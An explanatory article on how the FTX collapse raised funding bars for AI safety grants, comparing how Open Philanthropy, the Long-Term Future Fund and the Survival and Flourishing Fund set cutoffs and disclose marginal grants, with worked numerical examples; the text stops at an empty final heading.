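# The marginal AI safety grant after FTX: funding bars, grantmaker disclosure and where extra donations go

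## The next grant in line, and how the collapse of FTX changed it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropic funds pay for a good deal of it, from the budgets of whole research organisations to a few months' living costs for a student who wants to change fields. Donors can give to one of these funds, whose managers choose among the applicants. A new donation pays for the project that the managers would have turned down without it, which may be much weaker or stronger than the projects the fund is known for. That project receives the marginal grant, which is the one a funder would make with one more dollar or drop with one dollar less.

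In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, warned its supporters that people who give to charities may wrongly assume they are paying for the charities' average work, or even their best. The marginal grant in AI safety, the one an extra donation would fund, had just changed sharply because FTX, one of the field's largest funders, had collapsed within days in November 2022.

### Five projects and a budget for three

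Suppose a fund receives five applications for $100,000 each, and its managers score how much good each project would do. In arbitrary units, project A scores 90, B 60, C 30, D 20 and E 5. With $300,000 to spend, the fund pays for A, B and C. Its best grant scores 90 and its average grant scores 60.

Now a donor adds $100,000. A, B and C are already funded, so the gift pays for D and buys 20 units of good, a third of the fund's average and less than a quarter of its best. Another $100,000 would buy only 5. If the budget instead shrinks by a third to $200,000, the fund drops C and loses 30 units, only a sixth of its results. The average grant rises from 60 units to 75, so anyone who judged the fund by its average would think it had improved.

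The funding bar is the lowest quality per dollar that a funder will accept. In the example, the bar is at C, or 30 units per $100,000, when the fund has $300,000, and rises to B, or 60 units, when it has only $200,000. Cost matters as much as quality because a project that scored 45 but needed $300,000 would deliver only 15 units per $100,000, and a fund with its bar at C would reject it.

A fund's room for more funding is how much more it could spend before the value of its next grant falls below that of the donor's alternative, so it differs from donor to donor. For a donor who could do 15 units of good with $100,000 elsewhere, the fund has room for one more gift of that size, enough for D but not for E, while for a donor whose alternative is worth 25 it has none, though two applicants are still waiting. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted this even where it meant receiving less money, and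 told donors who rated another organisation's marginal work more highly to give there or to save.

Real funds are messier. Projects differ in cost, many can use half the money they ask for, and managers disagree about the scores.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, its then co-chief executive Berger (2023) reported that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Most of its giving has gone to global health, farm animal welfare and similar causes. About 30% of the total through 2022 went to areas that Open Philanthropy called longtermist, meaning aimed at improving the long-run future. In practice these were AI safety,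 biosecurity, and building a community of people around both.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was far smaller, and most of its managers held other jobs. It specialised in individuals and early-stage projects. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600. Historically, about 40% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, so a change in Open Philanthropy's views could also affect LTFF applicants. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026.

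The third funder, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than nine months. At its launch in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, reported that the fund had, by its own count, awarded $160 million by 1 September. That is more than 17 times what the LTFF granted in a full year. If longtermist areas took their usual 30% or so of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2022, they received about $200 million, so the Future Fund was already operating on a comparable scale. The comparison is rough,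 because Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending grew that year and its true figure may well be higher, while the Future Fund also paid for work well outside AI safety, on economic growth and better institutions.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor the LTFF published a bar for AI safety alone. The bars they described after the collapse were for longtermist grants, including biosecurity and community building. AI safety was the largest area under the LTFF's bar. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's broadly longtermist remit had in practice become mostly a focus on AI risk. At Open Philanthropy, AI was one of three areas under a common bar, so a figure for the whole portfolio may not hold for the AI grants alone.

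### November 2022

In early November 2022, FTX's customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars, fearing that the exchange did not have enough capital. The Future Fund's leadership resigned on the evening of 10 November. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. FTX and dozens of affiliated companies sought bankruptcy protection the next day (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*, Associated Press). Some grantees had made plans that depended on money they would now never receive, while others had the money but thought they might have to return it to FTX's creditors.

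Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but its co-founder and co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced on 10 November that it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) gave several reasons. If the FTX money vanished, Open Philanthropy would be choosing among many more projects and could fund a smaller share of them. Its own capital had fallen over the year with the stock market, and particularly with the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The community of people seeking longtermist grants was also growing, as was Open Philanthropy's rate of spending.

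Outsiders tended to focus mostly on the Meta share price. Karnofsky thought they gave it too much weight, because Meta stock was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some assumed and public estimates of their wealth left out money already in foundations. Even so, Berger later estimated that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by almost half over 2022.

Karnofsky did not yet know how far the bar would have to rise. Open Philanthropy had no exact formula for it, only general guidance on which requests grantmakers should fund generously, consider with care or reject, and that guidance now needed rewriting. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in all three longtermist areas, for what Karnofsky hoped would be a month or so. Staff would still honour existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption at core grantees and make some urgent grants that looked very likely to clear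 any future bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy would still accept applications, but most would have to wait. The pause ended around the turn of the year and a higher bar replaced it, as Karnofsky announced in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

Soon after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited the Future Fund's stranded grantees to apply for funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, staff wrote that they would judge these applicants by the same standard as everyone else, with some allowance for the value of continuity. They expected to turn some away, possibly a sizeable fraction.

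### Why one funder's failure raises the bar at the others

The five-project example shows how a project can lose its chance of a grant because a funder that never paid for it went bankrupt. Suppose a second fund had been paying for two more projects, F with a score of 70 and G with 50, also at $100,000 each. The second fund closes, and F and G apply to the first, which still has $300,000. Its managers now rank seven projects instead of five and choose A, F and B.

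| Situation of the first fund | Grants it makes | Average score | Bar | Next in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000, second fund open | A, B, C | 60 | 30 | D (20) |
| $300,000, second fund closed | A, F, B | 73 | 60 | G (50) |
| $200,000, second fund closed | A, F | 80 | 70 | B (60) |

C loses its grant, although its score is still 30, and G also goes unfunded. F, which had depended on the closed fund, still gets its grant. Before the closure the two funds together bought 300 units of good with $500,000, and afterwards the remaining $300,000 buys 220. An extra $100,000 from a new donor now does more good, because it buys G, worth 50, instead of D, worth 20. The last row adds a fall in the first fund's own budget, as happened to Open Philanthropy when its assets shrank, and the next $100,000 then buys 60. Growth in the number of good applicants also raises the value of the next grant,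 because it lengthens the list.

A funder can also raise its bar while spending more, if good applications grow faster than its budget. Berger expected Open Philanthropy to recommend over $700 million across all its causes in 2023, more than in 2022.

All this depends on F and G being good projects. If each had scored 10, the first fund would have rejected both and left its bar at C. Readers argued over this point in the comments under Karnofsky's statement. One, posting as Jakob, wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the next year. As Jakob remembered it, Open Philanthropy had long said that a shortage of good, ready projects limited its longtermist giving. Jakob argued that many such projects were now available, already running and vetted by people it trusted, and that saving them would reassure future founders that they could take a risk without being ruined by a funder's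 collapse. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted projects when money was plentiful and the bar was lower, so its approval did not show that a project would clear a higher bar. Ozden thought three-month exit grants might be a better use of the money than another year or more of support for weak projects.

Another commenter, Denkenberger, questioned whether the bar had to rise, arguing that anyone who expected the movement to keep attracting billionaires could justify spending at the 2022 rate through the funding gap. Jakob agreed in part, saying that a funder that can predict a lower bar in future should lower its bar already, but that a large, unexpected loss still raises it somewhat. The disagreement was therefore partly about future funding, which did grow again. By late 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a year, which makes the case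 for spending through the gap look stronger now than it could have in November 2022.

Applications to the LTFF averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023, according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). FTX's collapse can explain only some of this growth, because much of it came earlier. But the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that the collapse did add applicants, and that it made each decision harder and more consequential because there was less money elsewhere. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. The April 2023 report estimates that 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year would have missed the new bar, assuming that managers' scores meant the same thing throughout.

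The fund's acceptance rate also fell by about half, from 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023 to 19.3% over the next eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). That alone is weak evidence of a higher bar, since a wave of poor applications would also lower the rate. But the fund's managers reported in mid-2023 that applications had become more numerous and, on average, better.

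One of those managers, Linchuan Zhang, had recommended $200,000 in early 2022 for the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. In June 2023, Zhang was broadly glad of the grant and thought the team was doing at least as well as expected. But Zhang wrote that the same $200,000 was arguably much more costly than a year earlier, because so much other funding had disappeared.

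## How funders decide where the bar lies

Open Philanthropy used its pause on new longtermist grants to work out how far to raise its bar, and Karnofsky described the method in January 2023.

### Open Philanthropy's ranked list

Open Philanthropy staff began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly keeping the leaders' order. They relied on rough estimates of impact and intuition. Sometimes they split a grant in two, because the first $1 million given to an organisation may do much more good than the next.

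Rankers were told to compare any two grants by putting first the one Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. Taken literally, this favours big grants, since a $5 million grant would beat a $50,000 grant that did slightly more good per dollar. Karnofsky at first defended this, expecting the money saved by choosing the small grant to go to much weaker projects. After a discussion with Bastian Stern, Karnofsky came to favour ranking by impact per dollar. The rankers had probably done this anyway, because their instructions were vague.

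Staff could use the list to see which past grants any given budget would have covered. To find a budget, they estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital were to last between 20 and 50 years. If the capital earns a real return *r* and the foundation spends the same amount at the end of every year, the money lasts *n* years when that amount is a fraction *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) of the initial capital. Karnofsky gave the results for 20 and 50 years at a return of 5%, and the formula gives the results for shorter periods.

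| Years until the money runs out | Yearly spending, as a share of initial capital | Yearly spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | $231 million |
| 10 | 13% | $130 million |
| 20 | 8% | $80 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |

On the 20-year plan, $1 billion earns $50 million in the first year while the foundation spends $80 million, which leaves $970 million. The smaller sum earns less the next year, so the decline speeds up. About $620 million remains after ten years and almost nothing after twenty. A foundation that spends a bit under 5% a year never runs out.

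Karnofsky thought the gap between the 20-year and 50-year rates was not huge, though the shorter plan allows about 45% more spending each year. The split between causes mattered more. Open Philanthropy assumed longtermist work would end up with 30% to 50% of all its money, and the yearly budget is two-thirds larger at the top of that range than at the bottom.

Staff then divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and considered how much they would spend if they funded everything down to tier 2, tier 3 and so on. They decided, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants that did not take too long to investigate. Grantmakers were to avoid implying any long-term commitment to tier 5 grants, because Open Philanthropy might stop funding that tier if the number of good applications kept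 growing.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist projects over the 18 months would have qualified at tier 4 or better, and about 70% at tier 5 or better. Since only some tier 5 grants would now pass, Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the money would meet the new bar. That puts the bar slightly below the median dollar of past giving.

These percentages are shares of dollars, and the shares of applicants could be quite different. One reader searched the public grants database and found 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million in total. The ten largest made up more than half of that amount, so moving one or two of them across the bar would noticeably change the percentages.

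A ranking also puts grants in order without showing how much better one is than the next. When another reader asked whether the marginal grant now did two or three times as much good as before, Karnofsky had no good answer, and said the difficulty of making such estimates was a large part of why Open Philanthropy had chosen to rank. In the five-project example, managers who know only that C beats D can decide which to fund first, but they can't tell whether D does two-thirds as much good as C or a tenth as much. A donor needs to know that to compare D with some other use of the money.

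A new application passes the bar if grantmakers judge it at least as cost-effective as the weakest grants in tier 4. Open Philanthropy expected its grantmakers to know some of those grants well. Outsiders have not seen the list, so they know little about tier 4 beyond the percentages.

### Budget-based and value-based bars

Open Philanthropy has a budget-based bar. It chose a rate of spending and funded the best projects the money would cover. Karnofsky thought a value-based bar would be better in theory. To set one, a funder estimates how much good per dollar would be done by each grant it could make now and by the unknown grants it could make in future. It then funds everything better than the worst grant it would ever make.

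Suppose the fund in the five-project example has $600,000 to spend over two years and expects three more $100,000 applications next year, scoring 70, 25 and 10. If it spends $300,000 each year, it funds A, B and C now and all three new projects next year. Its bar drops from 30 to 10, and its grants produce 285 units of good. If it compares all eight projects at once, it also funds D this year and rejects the project scoring 10 next year. Its bar is then 20 in both years, and the total is 295.

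The gain depends on the forecast. If next year brings three projects that each score 70, the fund will have only $200,000 left and must reject one of them, because it has already spent the money for the third on a project that scores 20. Forecasting was the obstacle for Karnofsky. He had tried such calculations and seen others try, but none had produced advice he believed or understood well enough to follow over informal judgement. Doing them properly would take far more time, which Open Philanthropy preferred to spend on finding and assessing grants.

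The budget-based bar also depends on a forecast, though a cruder one. Karnofsky assumed that good projects would multiply faster than the available capital for a few years, and at about the same rate for a while after that. In the long run, Open Philanthropy would aim to spend its capital within about 20 years and hope that other funders had arrived by then. Under the new bar, its spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. That implies Open Philanthropy would start by spending around 4% of its capital a year. Karnofsky's example used a 5% return, so at that pace the capital would have grown.

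Some readers thought this far too slow for AI safety. One commenter, Bogdan, pointed out that many forecasters expected transformative AI well within 20 years, and asked why Open Philanthropy did not consider spending at least its AI money within five to ten years. At a 5% return, this would require spending 13% to 23% of the initial capital each year, roughly three to six times the starting rate.

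Karnofsky replied that even a funder who expected transformative AI in much less than 20 years might want to save money for the period just before it, when the best uses of money would be clearer. A 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was also some reason not to spend everything early. Faster spending would make sense if the projects below the bar were good enough, but Open Philanthropy had looked down the ranked list and was not persuaded that they were. The list was evidence on this point because it showed what a larger budget would have bought. But it contained only projects that someone had already funded, and a funder known to be spending three times as much might have attracted better ones.

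Another objection is that a bar tied to a foundation's capital rises when the stock market falls, so it is a poor measure of a project's absolute quality. One reader guessed that projects at the bottom of tier 4 and the top of tier 5 differed little in quality, and noted that the line between them could move with the markets or with how funding is split between causes.

That is true, but a value-based bar would move too. If the fund with $600,000 for two years lost $100,000, it would have to drop D, and its bar would rise from 20 to 25. The objection is more useful as a warning about how to read rejections, because a project can be well worth doing and still fall below the bar of a funder whose shares have dropped. Karnofsky likewise stressed that the 45% of past giving that no longer qualified had not been bad.

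The problem now extends beyond Meta's share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another major AI safety donor, had investments heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI company valuations would raise the bar at several funders at once. One commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since money might be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.

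### The Long-Term Future Fund's scores

The LTFF gave each application to one manager, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. According to one answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a question-and-answer session with the fund's managers, two or three people usually evaluated an application, with more for those close to the threshold or with more at stake. However, abergal wrote that by default only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second reader.

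With so few scores, one manager's opinion can change the average a lot. If two managers each give a project a 2 and one later raises their score to 3, the average rises from 2.0 to 2.5, which is as large as the whole increase in the threshold after FTX collapsed.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring application. This showed how much money the fund would need at each threshold.

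| Period | Threshold | Approximate six-month cost, given the applications of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | between $1 million and $5 million |

The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months while its threshold was 2.0, because fewer applications had reached that threshold. To keep the threshold at 2.0 with the applications of 2023, it would have had to spend a record amount.

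The scores are a poor guide to how much better one project is than another. The Long-Term Future Fund explained that its managers mainly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, not to track its expected cost-effectiveness. Once a project was clearly above or below the threshold, they had little reason to refine its score. This is a sensible use of part-time managers' hours, but it means that a 4 is not necessarily twice as good as a 2, and the gap between a 4 and a 4.5 may mean nothing. It also makes a large change in the bar harder to handle. When the threshold was 2.5, managers had no need to decide whether an application deserved a 2.8 or a 3.0, but that difference determined whether it qualified once the threshold rose to 2.9.

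### Spending within months or over decades

Donations moved the LTFF's bar quickly because the fund did not save for later years. If donations were unusually high in August, it would spread the money over the following months. But if they were unusually high for the whole year, by default it would seek more applications and lower the bar. In a year of low donations, it would raise the bar or refer applicants to other funders.

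The managers gave several reasons for this policy. They did not consider themselves experts on when longtermist money should be spent, and thought donors could decide that for themselves by choosing when to give. The fund could not invest aggressively, so money left in its bank account would probably earn less than it would with a donor or a large foundation. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to hand out money. The managers said they might reconsider the policy if they ever raised as much as $10 million for six months.

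In August 2023 the LTFF wanted to raise about $5 million for the next six months, so a gift of $1 million would have covered a fifth of its target. The same $1 million, added to the capital of a foundation on a 20-year plan, would raise the yearly budget by only $80,000. A donor to the LTFF could therefore have a visible effect on which projects got funded that autumn. The drawback was that applicants' chances depended partly on how fundraising had gone that season. Zhang said that the fund was holding applications that would have passed its old bar but not its current one, in case more money arrived, and that applicants were waiting longer for answers as a result.

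According to Zhang, who joined the LTFF in early 2022, the fund had earlier tried to some extent, in 2021 and 2022, to keep to a "shared longtermist bar", which in practice meant matching Open Philanthropy's. The reason for sharing a bar is that if one fund turns down projects worth 50 while another accepts projects worth 20, moving money from the second to the first does more good. It is hard to say how closely the two bars matched, because the LTFF had numerical scores, Open Philanthropy had general guidance for its grantmakers, and nobody has published a way to convert one into the other. The LTFF did have a well-informed go-between in Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund.

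The LTFF's and Open Philanthropy's funding bars diverged in 2023, especially after June, when the LTFF ran short of money. Zhang then expected the LTFF's marginal grants to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, and thought the typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would probably agree. The LTFF was not trying to keep its bar much above Open Philanthropy's, and if fundraising went well, the two would be roughly level again by about October.

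Zhang was comparing the two funders' marginal grants at the time. Open Philanthropy also had a very large reserve, and Zhang admitted to being very confused about the value of its last dollar. For some donors, a comparison with that last dollar may be more important. A value-based bar would also require an estimate of its value, and Karnofsky had found no convincing way to make one.

### A cutoff that nobody sets

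Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has no threshold score and no chosen tier. In its "S-process", short for simulation process, each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that goes round the evaluators in turn, allocating money from each one's share to the applicant where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each one directs.

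Lightcone Commons, a platform that LTFF manager Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opens the same method to many funders. They can back projects directly or defer to evaluators, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose one funder is giving away $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while a second is giving away $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, about $83,000 of it from the second funder.

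An example with two evaluators shows where the cutoff comes from. Ana and Ben each direct $150,000, and four projects need $100,000 each.

| Project | Ana's score | Ben's score | Average | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | Ana $50,000, Ben $50,000 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 35 | Ana $100,000 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | nobody |
| D | 20 | 80 | 50 | Ben $100,000 |

Ana's money runs out at projects she values at 60, and Ben's at projects he values at 70. Neither chose these cutoffs in advance. If another funder gives Ben $100,000 to allocate, project C gets its grant and both cutoffs fall. Ana's falls because Ben then pays a larger share of project A, which leaves her a little money for C.

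The LTFF's method of averaging scores would put C ahead of B, because neither evaluator dislikes C. The S-process funds B, because Ana is keen on it and has money to direct. In SFF's 2025 round, for instance, AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received a $200,000 recommendation, all of it from the three evaluators in one of the round's three groups. SFF gives consensus some weight through a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the money that year.

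A funding round's total budget is not settled until late in the process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations of $34.33 million, against an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. SFF had expected two of its groups of evaluators, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track directed $14.0 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. On Lightcone Commons, funders can join, leave or change their budgets up to the end of a round, and evaluators do not know in advance how much they will direct. Habryka therefore advises evaluators to rank many more projects than they expect to fund.

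This flexibility suited the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed in 2026. The fund planned to send most of its remaining money through the platform's first round, alongside much larger donors. It said its plan for the balance would not require it to lower its bar significantly to finish spending.

One weakness of the method is that if Ana knows Ben will pay for A, she can leave it off her list and spend the $50,000 on C. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and four-time SFF evaluator, accepted that people could game the system to some extent, but thought it would be obvious if they did.

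Mowshowitz was more worried about evaluators' time. SFF's 2026 round had over 200 applications after an initial filter, and evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on it. Mowshowitz spent more, still felt short of time, and found it impossible to keep that many projects in mind. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own fields, and Mowshowitz planned to do so. This should make the rankings better informed, but a project's chances then also depend on whether any evaluator with money to direct chooses to read its application.

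## What grants near the bar look like, and how much funders disclose

A threshold score of 2.9 means little to a donor who has never read an application with that score. In August 2023, when the LTFF was short of money and asking for donations, Zhang and Parikh published a list of hypothetical grants to show donors what their money would fund.

### Grants at five levels of funding

The Long-Term Future Fund's tiers show which projects it would add as it raised more money for the next six months, unlike Open Philanthropy's tiers, which group past grants. Parikh took the ranking of real applications that the fund had used for its cost estimates and divided it into tiers at total costs between $100,000 and $10 million. Zhang and Parikh then drew a few applications at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones.

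| Total raised | Two of the grants the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail; $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety organisation |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a PhD to spend a year on a new way of studying how models work inside; $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
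| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations; $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to change research topic after an earlier grant produced little; $58,000 for a junior researcher to hire a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations |
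| $10 million | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security; $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not find particularly valuable |

The totals are cumulative. If the fund raised $1.2 million, an example Zhang and Parikh used, the first $100,000 would pay for the top tier and the next $900,000 for the tier below. The remaining $200,000 would pay for only a twentieth, by cost, of the $4 million of projects in the $5 million tier. A donor who then added $100,000 would fund more projects from near the top of that tier. The published examples came from anywhere in it, so on average they were probably weaker than the projects this donor would fund.

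The fund was in roughly this position at the time, with about $1 million in reserves and firm promises for the next six months.

Zhang also described a typical borderline application. A student or recent graduate of a top university asks for six to twelve months' living costs to pursue a research project. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, likes the idea, but the fund's managers do not. The applicant seems above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would have narrowly passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed under the later threshold of 2.5. A donor can learn more from this description than from most of the listed examples because it includes the managers' doubts.

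The LTFF would have had to lower its bar further than ever before to reach the bottom of the list. With $10 million, it might instead have looked for better projects itself. It would refuse any project it expected to do net harm, however much money it raised, but the scores behind the list could hide such concerns. A zero was supposed to mean that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score that the project would do harm. But one manager usually gave a low positive score to projects they weakly suspected of being slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave negative scores in such cases and offered to withdraw them.

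### From a wide range of possible grants to a narrow one

In August the next grant could have come from several tiers, depending on fundraising. By November 2023 donations had arrived, and the managers had a clearer idea of how much they could spend each month and who was applying. Their second list had only ten cases, all based on applications from the previous three months that the fund had narrowly turned down for lack of money. The cases ranged from $7,000 to $130,000 and totaled $467,000.

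A software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. A British fellow at a Washington think tank needed $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require a green card. A third applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. This applicant's previous LTFF grant had gone fairly well, though its results were not in the top 5% of the past year's.

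These were among the most promising recent rejections, not typical ones. A reader suggested listing grants just above the bar instead, and learned that those looked similar because quality did not drop sharply at the bar. If so, a donor in November 2023 could expect an extra $100,000 to do nearly as much good as the weakest $100,000 of grants the fund was already making.

A project just below the bar can sometimes pass if it costs less. Another reader pointed out that a 20% cut in an applicant's pay would make the grant 25% more cost-effective. The fund made lower offers fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options that made these offers unattractive.

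The fund's bar then fell. In their report on grants up to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues advised donors to read the November cases as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

Late in 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more cases, costing between $6,000 and $175,000. The cheapest would pay someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The most expensive would fund three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. This list mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections without labelling them, which disappointed at least one reader. The missing verdicts may not matter much to a donor deciding whether to give, since the fund expected extra money to go to projects of similar or slightly lower quality. They matter more to an applicant trying to learn what the managers value. The descriptions don't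 help much with that, because they list each applicant's achievements but give no reasons for doubt.

### What the invented examples leave out

Zhang and Parikh fictionalised the grants to protect applicants' anonymity. In August they also asked people not to tailor applications to match the higher tiers. In November Parikh feared that the list would put off some people with promising projects, but decided that openness was worth the risk. The fear was reasonable, since one reader had commented under the August list that it had moved them somewhat towards thinking that funding their own work was a bad idea.

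The method also limits what a donor can learn. The fund's managers give heavy weight to an applicant's ability and fit with the project, but the August list describes each person in only a phrase. Of two recent graduates with the same degree and plan, one could deserve a grant and the other a rejection. The later lists give more detail, but because of the blending, some details attributed to one person may come from different people.

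Another reader objected that Zhang and Parikh had given every grant in a tier the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The middle 90% of LTFF grants ranged from about $2,000 to $169,000. If a tier contains ten grants of $10,000 and one of $150,000, a random draw will pick a small grant ten times out of eleven, although 60% of the money goes to the large one. Donors care about where their dollars go, so the reader proposed making each grant's chance of selection proportional to its size.

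The samples were also thinnest where donors most needed them. In the $5 million tier, five examples represented $4 million of projects. Four of them cost $107,500 in total, and the fifth had only an hourly rate.

Invented grants have no outcomes to check. The fund's payout reports describe real grants, sometimes with results, but Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were not representative of the average grant, and certainly not of the marginal one. For example, the fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing, and his team published a benchmark that tests whether models keep following instructions in unfamiliar situations. The managers were excited about the project because it was cheap and tractable, so it was probably well above the bar.

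One highlighted grant, $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, was much closer to the bar. The nonprofit maintains websites and other infrastructure for AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar. Some managers thought the group was spreading itself too thin over about 15 projects, and that its work might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The fund approved the grant by vote. It generally leaned towards projects that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about, hoping to find a few big successes.

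People can disagree about a grant's value even when its results are public. The LTFF had supported independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable concepts inside language models. The AI company Anthropic was also pursuing this line of work, which Zhang considered one of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable than the independent one. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the technical expertise to settle it.

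### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's tiers

Open Philanthropy had a ranked list of real grants, so it could have shown outsiders which ones lay near its bar. In a comment on its announcement of the new bar, one reader asked it to publish the whole list. The reader pointed out that in global health, both Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell were specific about who was above and below the bar.

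This reader had a practical interest in the answer because Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, found it harder to judge what funders wanted in biosecurity than in global health. That made it more hesitant to start organisations that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams. The reader also thought a public list would help other funders find gaps. They said their own criticism of the LTFF for neglecting policy work had led other funders to look into the area, and that they could write it only because the LTFF's grants were public.

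The comparison with GiveWell is limited because GiveWell estimates how much good a charity does per dollar. Open Philanthropy's ranking would have helped founders guess what the funder wanted, but it would not have given donors such an estimate.

Opponents mostly worried that people would misread the tiers. People would attach a tier to a whole organisation when staff had judged only one grant to it, even though different parts of its work could belong in different tiers. Staff had also used private information that readers would not have. One commenter added that Open Philanthropy had drawn up the list quickly and for one purpose, so it would be safer to treat each placement as accurate to within one tier. A grant in tier 4 might then belong in tier 3, safely above the bar, or in tier 5, which Open Philanthropy would fund only under certain conditions.

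Several people offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their organisations' tiers, even if the results were bad. They included people from the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented students, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Grantees apparently did not know their tiers, so these offers were not biased towards good results. If Open Philanthropy told grantees their tiers before asking permission to publish them, those with good tiers would be more likely to agree.

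Asking permission would also take time. One commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees. The commenter expected many of them to want to see their tiers and perhaps dispute them, which could harm Open Philanthropy's relationships with them. Another thought half a dozen volunteers would provide most of the benefit. The person from Atlas later retracted their offer because they no longer trusted readers to interpret the numbers correctly, though they still wanted Atlas to know its tier.

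Much of the risk of misreading came from attaching tiers to named organisations. The reader who had asked for the list suggested removing names and exact amounts, which would have reduced that risk, spared staff most of the negotiation, and still shown outsiders real grants near the bar.

### Public grants and private ones

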